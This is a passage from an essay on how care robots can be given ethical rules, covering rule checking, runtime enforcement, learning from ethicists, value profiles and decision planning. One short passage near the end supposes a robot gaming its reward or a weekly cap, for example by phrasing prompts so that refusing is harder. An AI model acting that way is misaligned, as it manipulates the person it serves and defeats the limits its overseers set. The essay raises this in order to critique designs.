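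Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a doctor, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, some of them care robots. Feng and colleagues report 62 faults in the rules. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report 40 for what appears to be the same exercise. Even the lower figure suggests that experts often write rules that interact in ways they didn't intend. Kolyakov and colleagues then tried an improved version of the software with four practitioners. It helped them understand conflicts but was less helpful with insufficient rules. When it listed more than four rules that might need changing, using the list was much like reading the whole set.

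Conflicts can also appear after the robot is in use, because people change their minds. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect. The profile rules out the tracking already under way, but stopping it would leave the patient's vital signs unmonitored, so the controller gets stuck. A developer could settle this beforehand by having the robot stop tracking at once and tell the patient what it can no longer monitor. Someone should also rerun the checks whenever a person's consent changes, which could happen many times over five years.

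### Building the robot or cancelling it

Once the rules pass these checks, developers connect each term to the robot's sensors and controls. Calinescu and colleagues want the rules to shape the training data, so that it includes, for example, falls with and without assent. They also turn the rules into guardrails, separate programs that check the robot's decisions and block those that break a rule. Developers can change a guardrail without retraining the robot.

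The last stage is to verify the design. Engineers draw the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language that software can translate into tock-CSP, and a model checker looks for any sequence of events that breaks a rule. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers accidentally designed the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get the user's assent and call for help, so it calls after five minutes when the rule allows four. The software shows the whole sequence of events, so the engineers can see which part of the design caused the delay.

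Any stage can end in a decision not to build the robot. The people involved may fail to agree on its rules, or it may need a capability that is too expensive or doesn't exist. Removing a harmful capability may also leave the robot with nothing useful to do. Suppose ALMI's developers couldn't find a reliable way to tell an unconscious person from one who was refusing help. They would have to choose between a robot that ignores refusals and one that may leave an unconscious person on the floor. If users and carers rejected both, the developers should drop the emergency function or cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues rightly call cancellation a positive outcome, but a company that has already spent its budget may disagree. Somebody outside the company should therefore have the power to stop the project.

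### Finding the exceptions for refused medicine

The hardest part of writing a rule is usually thinking of its exceptions. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) look for exceptions with a decision ladder, a diagram psychologists use to show how people reach decisions. The left side goes up from noticing a signal to understanding the situation. At the top, people compare the options with their goals. The right side goes down from the chosen goal to tasks and actions. Townsend and colleagues leave the lower steps to the robot, but want people to make the choice at the top in advance.

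In their example, a timer tells the robot that medicine is due, the robot reminds the user, and she refuses. The robot then looks up whether the medicine is critical to her health. Preventing harm conflicts here with respecting autonomy. Townsend and colleagues set two default rules, putting harm prevention first for critical medicine and autonomy first for the rest. They then ask when each default would be wrong. Some critical medicine can wait a couple of hours, and repeated refusals of a minor medicine may deserve attention. Each answer becomes a defeater, an exception to the default, so the rules now cover four cases.

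| Medicine refused | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Asthma inhaler | Gives it and calls support immediately |
| Critical but not urgent | Antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls support |
| Not critical | Vitamin tablet | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, refused ten times in a row | Vitamin tablet | Calls support and restarts the count |

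The table follows Townsend and colleagues' prose description, which differs from their formal rules. In the prose, the two-hour delay applies when urgency is moderate or low. The formal rule applies it only when urgency is below medium, so the robot would give a medicine of medium urgency within one minute. The formal rule also requires action "within" two hours, which would allow the robot to act after five minutes. The checks described above might not reveal either difference, because both versions can be free of conflict. A developer could find such mistakes by asking the nurse about examples, such as "She refuses an antibiotic at nine o'clock. When should the robot try again?"

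The rules for critical medicine have a more basic problem. They have the robot give the medicine to someone who has just refused it, and they include no measure of whether that person has capacity, although an adult with capacity may refuse even vital treatment. Ruth's robot may never use force, so it would be better to replace "give it and call support" with "offer it again and call the nurse". How quickly the robot calls would still depend on how urgent the medicine is.

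The count of ten would not suit Ruth either. If she refused her tablets on six scattered mornings in a month, she would never reach ten refusals in a row, so nobody would hear about it. A rule based on the number of refusals in 30 days would detect the pattern.

Townsend and colleagues say that their method isn't guaranteed to find every defeater and that interviews with stakeholders are still to come, and they don't claim to have made the right choices. They suggest asking stakeholders to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. A nurse who imagined being the patient could well object to a robot that gives medicine after the patient has said no.

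### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues described a system that applies such rules during operation, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their enforcement program runs alongside the robot's own software. It monitors the conditions relevant to the rules, works out what the robot must do, and sends the robot tasks that override its existing plan. Staff can replace the rules while the robot is working.

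The team wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, if the patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do. If exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

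For each rule, De Sanctis and colleagues record which principles it supports and which it compromises. For example, when a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat, unless their blood sugar is low. The team notes that this reduces harm but compromises dignity and autonomy somewhat. Recording this tradeoff is useful because a patient or nurse can then dispute it. But the rule doesn't check whether the patient is a competent adult who has decided to eat anyway.

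Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews. All had published on SLEEC methods and worked in areas related to computer science. They generally found the rules correct but suggested changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. They disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects autonomy or just follows the law. No patients or nurses took part, and they might have had more to say about a robot that withholds food.

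The order of the exceptions can also cause trouble. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate chains of "unless" clauses into ordinary logic, and the enforcement program uses their translation. Their example is a robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The rule becomes:

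- If *a* and *d*, open the curtains.
- If *a*, not *d* and not *h*, keep them closed and explain.
- If *a*, not *d* and *h*, open them.

On Troquard and colleagues' reading, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. This works well for curtains, but not for the rehabilitation robot's mealtime rule. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently instead. If they are in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. The last exception is a risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which makes the robot alert the nurse. But that risk counts only if the patient is in REM sleep. Under this rule, a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat, and the robot doesn't alert the nurse.

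In Calinescu and colleagues' description of defeaters, by contrast, the outermost exception that holds determines what the robot does, so it would alert the nurse for the patient who is awake. A developer who moved the rule from one group's software to the other's could therefore change a patient's care without changing the rule's wording. De Sanctis and colleagues do say, about the exercise rule, that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems, but then someone must check that it does.

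To test the enforcement program, the team generated 750 cases with random conditions and compared the robot's instructions with the expected ones. All 750 matched, which is good evidence that the program follows the rules as written. But the expected instructions were based on the same reading of "unless" as the program, so a reminder for the patient with low blood sugar would have counted as correct.

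Enforcement added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, too little to notice in conversation. The team also ran 5,500 tests on artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the delay was still below 300 milliseconds for many sets of around 300 clauses. The nine real rules had only about 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to limit the method soon.

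The tests used a real but simple robot, and a program supplied the conditions in place of its sensors. The team also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which showed exercises and asked the user how to continue. That prototype did not implement time limits, so it couldn't enforce the one-minute rest. It also couldn't have handled ALMI's fall and smoke rules, which depend on deadlines.

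### What a proof takes for granted

The main advantage of formal proof over statistical testing is that it can cover every sequence of events in a model, including combinations that testers might never try, such as a refusal followed by a fire. But the proof applies only to the model, so if the robot's motors are slower than the RoboChart diagram specifies, a proof that it calls within four minutes may not hold in Ruth's kitchen.

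The proof also depends on what the robot perceives. Getir Yaman and colleagues treat a measure as a question that always has an immediate answer. Some measures come from reliable sensors, but a robot might have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Assent can be just as uncertain if Ruth says "I suppose so". If a robot detects 95% of falls and, independently, interprets 95% of answers correctly, it will have the right information in only about 90% of falls, however well it follows its rules.

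How a detector reports an event can matter as much as its accuracy. ALMI's revised rule starts a one-minute ban on calling for help whenever the robot finds someone on the floor who is responsive and refuses help. If the detector reports the same fall every 30 seconds, each report starts a new ban before the last one ends. The robot may then never be allowed to call, and the conflict with the smoke rule returns. The developer has to define one fall as one event and check that the detector treats it that way.

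The rules may be incomplete. De Sanctis and colleagues count a robot's situation as "ethics-respectful" when none of its rules is triggered, on the assumption that the rules cover everything relevant. Without that assumption, any mistake that nobody had thought of would count as respectful. If Ruth's robot has no rule about visitors, for example, it could announce her missed tablet to her friends and still meet the definition. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what seems obviously reasonable to people can be very hard to write as requirements. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they list how to decide when a set of rules is sufficient as an unsolved problem.

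Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. The developer must therefore decide how long each answer remains valid. Otherwise, the robot could obey a verified consent rule while relying on an answer that Ruth forgot years ago.

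## Learning from ethicists' judgments and from the person cared for

People who write rules for a robot have to think of the exceptions in advance, and they often miss some. Judging a particular case is usually easier. A nurse who can't state a general rule about refused medicine may still know at once whether to ask a particular patient again. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a series of programs that infer rules from such judgments. Other researchers draw the robot's moral guidance from health data, ordinary people's judgments, or the person who lives with the robot.

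### Scoring a refusal

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, added up pleasure and displeasure. They abandoned its utilitarian theory because it can allow someone to violate one person's rights to benefit others. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in a given case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is weightier, so a machine needs another way to decide.

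*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. An ethicist scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

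Trying again scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the person understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. Nobody forces treatment in this dilemma, so −2 never occurs.

The program learned from four cases. The scores in the table are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

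| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Medicine that only eases a virus, because of untrue rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
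| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The program learns from the last column, which shows how much better or worse the right option does than the wrong one on each duty.

A weighted sum of the duties cannot fit even these four cases if the weights are fixed and positive. Let the weights be *h*, *b* and *a*. Accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*. Trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires 2*h* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so 4*h* + 4*b* must be greater than 4*a*. Together, these requirements make 3*a* greater than 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive.

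### How the program finds a rule

The Andersons used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. Each judged case provides two examples, one comparing the right option with the wrong one and one comparing them in reverse. The rule must accept the first and reject the second. It consists of thresholds, the minimum differences required between the options.

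*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) sets out the procedure for a later program that can learn about any dilemma. In a small example with only harm and autonomy, a woman refuses medicine and will come to some harm without it. Notifying a nurse scores +1 for harm and −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. An ethicist says the robot should notify the nurse, so the rule must accept the score difference (+2, −2) and reject the reverse, (−2, +2).

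1. The program starts with both thresholds at −2, the lowest possible difference, so the rule accepts everything.
2. It raises the harm threshold to −1. The rule now rejects (−2, +2) and still accepts (+2, −2).
3. The ethicist adds a refusal that harms nobody, and says the robot should keep quiet. The rule must now also accept (0, +2) and reject (0, −2), but it accepts both.
4. The program raises the harm threshold to +1. This excludes (0, −2), but also the correct choice (0, +2).
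5. To get that choice back, the program adds an alternative clause and raises its thresholds until it excludes both wrong choices. This happens when both thresholds are −1.

An option is preferable under the finished rule if its harm difference is at least +1, or if its harm and autonomy differences are both at least −1. The robot therefore prevents harm where it can and otherwise respects the refusal.

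GenEth also detects when an ethicist's judgments contradict each other. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the ethicist must either change an answer or say what distinguishes the cases, which may be a feature nobody had listed or a finer difference of degree. This check is one of the method's main strengths, because a committee can easily write down two incompatible judgments without noticing.

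### From four cases to eighteen

MedEthEx's dilemma has only 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal. The program learned a rule from the four training cases that gave the approved answer in the other 14. An option is preferable if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

| Minimum differences | In plain words | Cases settled |
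|---|---|---|
| Autonomy +3 | Accept a fully autonomous refusal, whatever is at stake | 9 |
| Harm −1, benefit −3, autonomy −1 | Accept a less autonomous refusal if there is no harm and at most a small benefit at stake | 2 |
| Harm +1, autonomy −2 | Try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and any harm is at stake | 6 |
| Benefit +3, autonomy −2 | Try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake | 1 |

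The method got all 14 cases right, but this is far from showing that it can deal with patients. The cases differ in only three respects, and half of them have the same answer because the refusal is fully autonomous.

Two later accounts misreport the learned rule. In the original paper, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and the patient risks either some harm or the loss of a large benefit. *Robot Be Good*, which the Andersons wrote for general readers in Scientific American, leaves out the condition about autonomy. Misselhorn writes that caregivers should "override" the decision, although the original option was only to try again to change the patient's mind. A robot built from the magazine version would keep challenging the man with religious objections.

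### Reminders that become more urgent

MedEthEx gives advice that a person can choose to follow. EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", applies the same rule itself to decide when to remind someone about medicine and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of the medicine, and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot's scores for harm and benefit change as time passes after a missed dose.

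Suppose that the full loss comes after eight hours, that the scores change steadily, and that notifying gains as much as keeping quiet loses. If the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the thresholds give these times:

| What the person stands to lose | Difference after eight hours | When the robot notifies someone |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 4 | After 2 hours |
| Some harm | 2 | After 4 hours |
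| A large benefit | 4 | After 6 hours |
| A small benefit | 2 | Never |

Misselhorn considers this better than a device that calls the doctor after every third refusal, because the robot's response depends on what the medicine does. It still wouldn't suit Ruth's tablets. Missing one does her little harm, so the nurse might reasonably enter no harm and a small benefit. If the clock restarts with every dose, the robot could stay silent for 30 mornings in a row. It would need to plan over a longer period to detect the problem.

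The Andersons put the rule into Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. It could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk about it and email the overseer. As far as they knew, no earlier robot had used an ethical principle to choose its actions.

A care robot also has to choose between reminding someone and doing something else. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a robot that scores six actions on seven duties and performs the one its learned rule ranks highest. In the example below, it chooses to give a reminder. The table leaves out three duties on which every action scores 0: preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility.

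| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Give the reminder | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the person | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the person | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Only the reminder honours a commitment. Notifying the overseer counts as a worse violation of autonomy than warning the person directly, which fits what Ruth told the technician about Miriam. But privacy isn't among the seven duties, so if Ruth had friends to tea, the reminder would get the same scores and the robot would have no reason to wait until they left. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports that the team later ran the system in simulation and on a physical robot.

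### The antibiotic under a different rule

The Andersons later used GenEth to learn a new rule for medication reminders. According to Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, notifying the overseer is preferable to keeping quiet if any of these conditions holds:

- The harm difference is at least +1.
- The benefit difference is at least +3.
- The harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.

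Misselhorn's milder version of the antibiotic case can test this rule. Someone refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and understands the consequences, which are not too serious. In this version, trying to persuade the person replaces notifying someone else.

| | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Persuade minus accept | +2 | +2 | −3 |

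The two rules give opposite answers for the same scores. The harm difference of +2 meets the first condition of the reminder rule, so that rule favours persuading. MedEthEx's rule favours accepting, because accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy.

The reminder rule wasn't meant for this comparison. Its autonomy scale stops at +1, so it can't represent the difference between a fully autonomous refusal and a doubtful one. But reducing the +2 to +1 wouldn't change the answer, because the first condition ignores autonomy. This follows from how the program learns, which is by raising a threshold only when an example requires it. The finished rule fits all its training cases, so none of them can have been a case where harm was at stake but the robot should still have kept quiet. Without such an example, the program learned a rule under which autonomy never outweighs harm.

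Telling a nurse about a refusal is also milder than pressing someone to give up a religious conviction, so the rule may be reasonable for its original purpose. But a developer might wrongly reuse it for religious refusals because both problems involve refused medicine and the same three duties. Developers could easily fix this by adding the religious refusal as a training case, extending the autonomy scale and retraining the program. A person who can assess capacity would then need to tell the robot which refusals are fully autonomous.

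### Testing the rules on ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and the program's choice never went against the majority.

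One of the five ethicists worked on the project, and she agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases the program had learned from, so they tested whether ethicists shared the project's judgments more than whether the rules worked in new situations. Because the dilemmas were written, the test couldn't show whether a robot would score a real refusal correctly.

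The ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again when a patient refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson find this disagreement less worrying because they think the question is too sensitive for a machine to handle anyway. But a care robot makes this decision whenever it offers a tablet again after a patient has refused it.

### Other sources of moral judgment

Cloos, in *The Utilibot Project*, proposes a home robot that tries to maximise the user's well-being without relying on ethicists' verdicts on cases. As Misselhorn describes it, the user first fills in a questionnaire about medical history, medicines and habits such as smoking. A wearable device tracks signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and sensors in the home record what is happening around the person. One part of the program models the user's health, another models how the surroundings affect it, and a third estimates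 the value of each possible action. A planner then picks the action with the greatest expected benefit, which in an emergency might be calling an ambulance or giving aspirin.

The Utilibot might well detect an approaching heart attack before anyone else did, but it measures well-being mainly through health. Misselhorn objects that the design requires a great deal of sensitive data without raising the question of privacy. Such a robot would treat Ruth's ban on bedroom monitoring only as a gap in its information. It also couldn't distinguish refusing a dose on principle from forgetting it, since both have the same effect on the body.

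According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014, people make moral judgments by quickly evaluating someone's character or intentions, what the person does, and the result. If all three seem good or all three seem bad, the judgment is easy. Otherwise, people have to weigh them against each other. A care robot could use this model to assess requests. Suppose a neighbour asks it to open Ruth's pill box. The deed is the same whether the neighbour wants to refill the box or take some tablets for herself, but the robot's answer should depend on her intentions. The Andersons' scores leave out intentions because they describe only the options.

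A model of how people judge will also include their mistakes. A robot trained on the ratings from the Finnish nursing experiments, for example, would learn to blame a nurse for an unrelated death.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, want to avoid relying on moral intuitions at all. They argue that irrelevant details can sway intuitions, that professional ethicists' intuitions are probably no more reliable than other people's, and that the Andersons' method has nothing to offer where ethicists disagree. They start instead from the idea that every action has reasons, so anyone can write it as a plan: "if these conditions hold, do this". A plan must pass three tests:

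1. **Generalisation.** The plan's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. Lying for convenience fails, because if everybody did it, nobody would believe the lies.
2. **Autonomy.** The plan must not interfere with other people's coherent plans, unless they have given informed consent.
3. **Utility.** The agent must be able to believe rationally that no other available action that passes the first two tests would do more good.

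The autonomy test handles some difficult cases well. If a woman plans to cross the road once it is clear, pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen doesn't interfere with her plan. Likewise, when Ruth asks for a second dose in the third year, her plan is to take the tablet if she hasn't had it yet, so the robot doesn't violate her autonomy by declining to bring another.

The test is less convincing when the robot reports a refusal. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make her more comfortable. The Andersons say the robot should not notify anyone. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying the supervisor doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because her wish for secrecy is a preference and not a plan. They say the robot needs her informed consent only if she would lose privileges she had planned to use. But Ruth could say that she plans to decide for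 herself who hears about her health. Whether the robot wrongs her then depends on how the programmer describes what she is doing. Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify the plans and decide what it is rational to believe. They say this calls for judgment only about facts, but Ruth's case suggests that it calls for moral judgment too.

They also object that the Andersons' scores can't protect one person against large gains for many. If 10,000 shareholders would benefit from a false accusation against a manager, they say, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to rule out the accusation. This would be true if the program added up the scores, but it uses thresholds. Both of MedEthEx's clauses for trying again require an autonomy difference of at least −2, so no amount of benefit can make up for a worse violation. The objection applies more to the later reminder rule,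 because its first two conditions have no autonomy threshold.

### Learning one person's values

All these methods would give Ruth and her neighbour the same rule. Misselhorn instead proposes a robot that acts as its user's "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. It would keep a value profile, which records how that person ranks values such as privacy, safety and independence.

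Developers would start with the values in Nussbaum and Sen's list of capabilities, and use interviews or focus groups to find out what they mean to people who need care. They would then write scenarios in which these values conflict, such as how soon the robot should intervene if the user stops moving, or whether it should constantly report medical readings to a hospital. The user would choose an answer for each scenario, and the robot would use the answers to rank the values and apply that ranking to new situations. The user could overrule the robot at any point, and it would adjust the ranking in response. The robot would also check that it was working properly and switch itself off if it became unsafe.

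Inferring values from choices is the hard part. Suppose Ruth says she doesn't want the robot to alert Miriam when she has been still for an hour. She may care about privacy, she may not want to worry Miriam, or she may just like a nap after lunch. In a second scenario, the alert could go to the nurse instead. If Ruth accepts that, her concern was probably Miriam. If she still refuses, the robot could ask about an hour without movement mid-morning. The profile should include any reasons she gives, because a ranking of values alone, with privacy at the top, might lead the robot to close doors she likes to keep open.

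Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister have proposed a similar division of work, in which designers build in the values that every care robot should respect, and the robot settles other trade-offs while caring for a particular person. Ruth's robot might be built never to deceive her, for example, but learn from her how much reminding she will put up with.

A tunable assistant gives the user more direct control, through settings that change how it balances values. This is easier to inspect than a learned profile, but a small adjustment can have surprising effects. Suppose Ruth can set the harm difference at which the robot notifies the nurse to 1, 2 or 3. With the eight-hour clock used earlier, a simple calculation gives these results:

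| Setting | Severe harm at stake | Some harm at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notifies after 2 hours | Notifies after 4 hours |
| 2 | Notifies after 4 hours | Notifies after 8 hours |
| 3 | Notifies after 6 hours | Never notifies |

Moving from 2 to 3 delays one kind of message by two hours and stops the other entirely. A slider labelled from "safety" to "independence" would hide this. Ruth should instead see what the robot will do, such as "I won't tell the nurse about this tablet at all". The developer should check every combination of settings beforehand and remove any that could leave her without help in an emergency.

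### Who decides which values count

Misselhorn objects mainly that the Andersons' approach is paternalistic, because experts alone decide what matters in someone else's care. It isn't clear who counts as an expert in ethics, how many a project needs, or why their answers should bind Ruth when reasonable people disagree. The Andersons later gave some weight to crowdsourced opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds paternalism by the majority to paternalism by experts.

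The Andersons reply that machines should act only where ethicists agree, and that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. Hooker and Kim answer that a robot sometimes can't avoid choosing. The Andersons' reply is still good enough for the outer limits of a robot's behaviour, since a developer doesn't need Ruth's value profile to know that the robot mustn't hold her down. It is much weaker for questions such as how often to mention a tablet, where ethicists have no special knowledge of what Ruth can bear. Ethicists' judgments could therefore set the limits, and Ruth's profile could guide the robot within them.

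Another objection is that three duties leave out too much. Misselhorn mentions self-esteem, company, enjoyment, play and intimacy, and doubts that numbers can capture all of these or that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. GenEth can add a duty whenever an ethicist finds that two cases with the same scores deserve different answers, but someone has to think of those cases first. A reminder given in private and one given in front of friends would reveal the missing duty of privacy, and a person who has received both is more likely than an ethicist to suggest them. The moral avatar has the same weakness, since Ruth can rank only the values that the developers' scenarios raise.

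A robot that follows a personal profile could also serve its user in ways that harm other people. Misselhorn answers that the robot works within a fixed framework, so it wouldn't help a user insult the neighbours, even one who enjoys it. She also argues that a robot caring for one person needn't weigh the well-being of family and friends, who can usually look after themselves. This argument may dismiss their interests too quickly. If Ruth values company above everything and the robot rings Miriam at three every morning, Miriam needs a way to refuse the calls.

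The most serious limitation is that many people can't set a profile or correct one. Misselhorn intends the moral avatar for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. According to Respess and colleagues, mild cognitive impairment affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, and care robots might help these people stay at home. A strict reading of Misselhorn's limit would exclude Ruth from the first year onward, although she could rank her values perfectly well then. It would be fairer to ask whether a person can make these particular choices, with help if she needs it.

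By the fifth year, continued learning could do harm. If Ruth keeps overruling the robot, it can't tell whether her values have changed or she no longer understands what it is offering. It may also count her silence as approval if she stops overruling it. The robot should still leave the room when she tells it to, but it should stop using her reactions to update her profile. The people who decide with her or for her can then use the old profile as evidence.

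## Planning over months and years

A value profile records what Ruth cares about, but it doesn't show the cumulative effect of many small choices on her. Most of the methods described so far evaluate one choice at a time, which is how EthEl could miss a month of refused tablets. To account for slow effects, a robot has to compare whole courses of action, usually with a Markov decision process.

### A plan for every situation

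A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. A reward is a number that rates each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state.

One state might be "Tuesday, ten in the morning, Ruth slept well and has just refused a walk". The robot can ask again or drop the subject, and each action makes some later states more likely. The value *V* of a state *s* under the best policy is:

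*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

Here *T* is the transition probability, *R* the reward, γ the discount factor and *s*′ the next state. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state. If Ruth's earlier refusals matter, the developer must include a count of them in the state, or the robot will plan as though each refusal were her first.

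Rewards are easy to get wrong. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes an economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she began force-feeding him water. Similarly, a robot that earned points for turning refusals into walks could earn more by suggesting walks when Ruth was sure to refuse at first.

### What the robot cannot see

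The basic model assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. A care robot can't see pain or mood, so it needs the partially observable version, in which it keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities from what it observes.

Suppose Ruth's hip hurts on 20% of mornings. She refuses a walk 70% of the time when it hurts and 30% of the time when it doesn't. After one refusal, the probability that she is in pain is (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 37%. A second refusal raises it to 58%. A good policy would then have the robot ask about her hip, because the answer would help it choose what to do next. The 58% figure assumes the two refusals are independent evidence, which is wrong if she refused both times because she was watching television.

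*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that three patients can call for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The calls deliberately leave out how urgent the need is, because patients might exaggerate to get served first. The robot relies on probabilities instead, which seems a bad trade-off for a patient in cardiac arrest.

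Moral facts can also be hidden from the robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a 2020 survey, describes an approach in which the robot isn't given the ethical principle and has to learn it while acting. In a home, the robot would learn from mistakes that affect Ruth.

### Twenty refusals a week

Suppose that in the second year the robot keeps suggesting short walks and Ruth refuses 20 times a week. A walk is worth 5 points to her health, and being asked again costs 1 point in annoyance. Six of the refusals come in the morning, when a second prompt works 60% of the time. The other 14 come in the afternoon, when it works 30% of the time. The expected gain from asking again is:

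- in the morning, 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 points
- in the afternoon, 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 points

Dropping the subject scores 0, and asking again scores higher in all 20 comparisons each week, so the robot overrides 1,040 refusals over a year. No single prompt does much harm, but a woman may stop saying no if the robot overrides her nearly three times a day.

Planning ahead doesn't solve this on its own. With these numbers, a planner would add up 52 good weeks. The planner could detect the harm only if its model included that harm, for example as a small chance after each prompt that Ruth gives up refusing. Nobody knows how large that chance is. A weekly cap of, say, five repeat prompts is cruder, but Ruth can understand it and set it herself.

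| | No cap | Five a week |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overridden in a year | 1,040 | 260 |
| Extra walks in a week | 7.8 | 3 |
| Points in a week | 19 | 10 |

The cap changes when the robot asks as well as how often. On Monday afternoon it accepts a refusal, because it will probably have a better use for the prompt on a later morning. On Sunday afternoon it treats the cap as a quota and asks again if it has prompts left, since half a point is better than nothing. To prevent this, the developer could also ban repeat prompts in the afternoon. The robot might also get around the cap by asking "Shall we go now or in ten minutes?", which makes refusing harder.

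### Putting the constraint on the policy

A developer could instead discourage repeat prompts by raising their cost in points. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two reasons not to. Small changes to the rewards can change behaviour in unpredictable ways, and a single score requires an exchange rate between the task and morality. They keep the two apart by choosing the policy π that solves:

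maximise *V*(π), subject to ρ(π)

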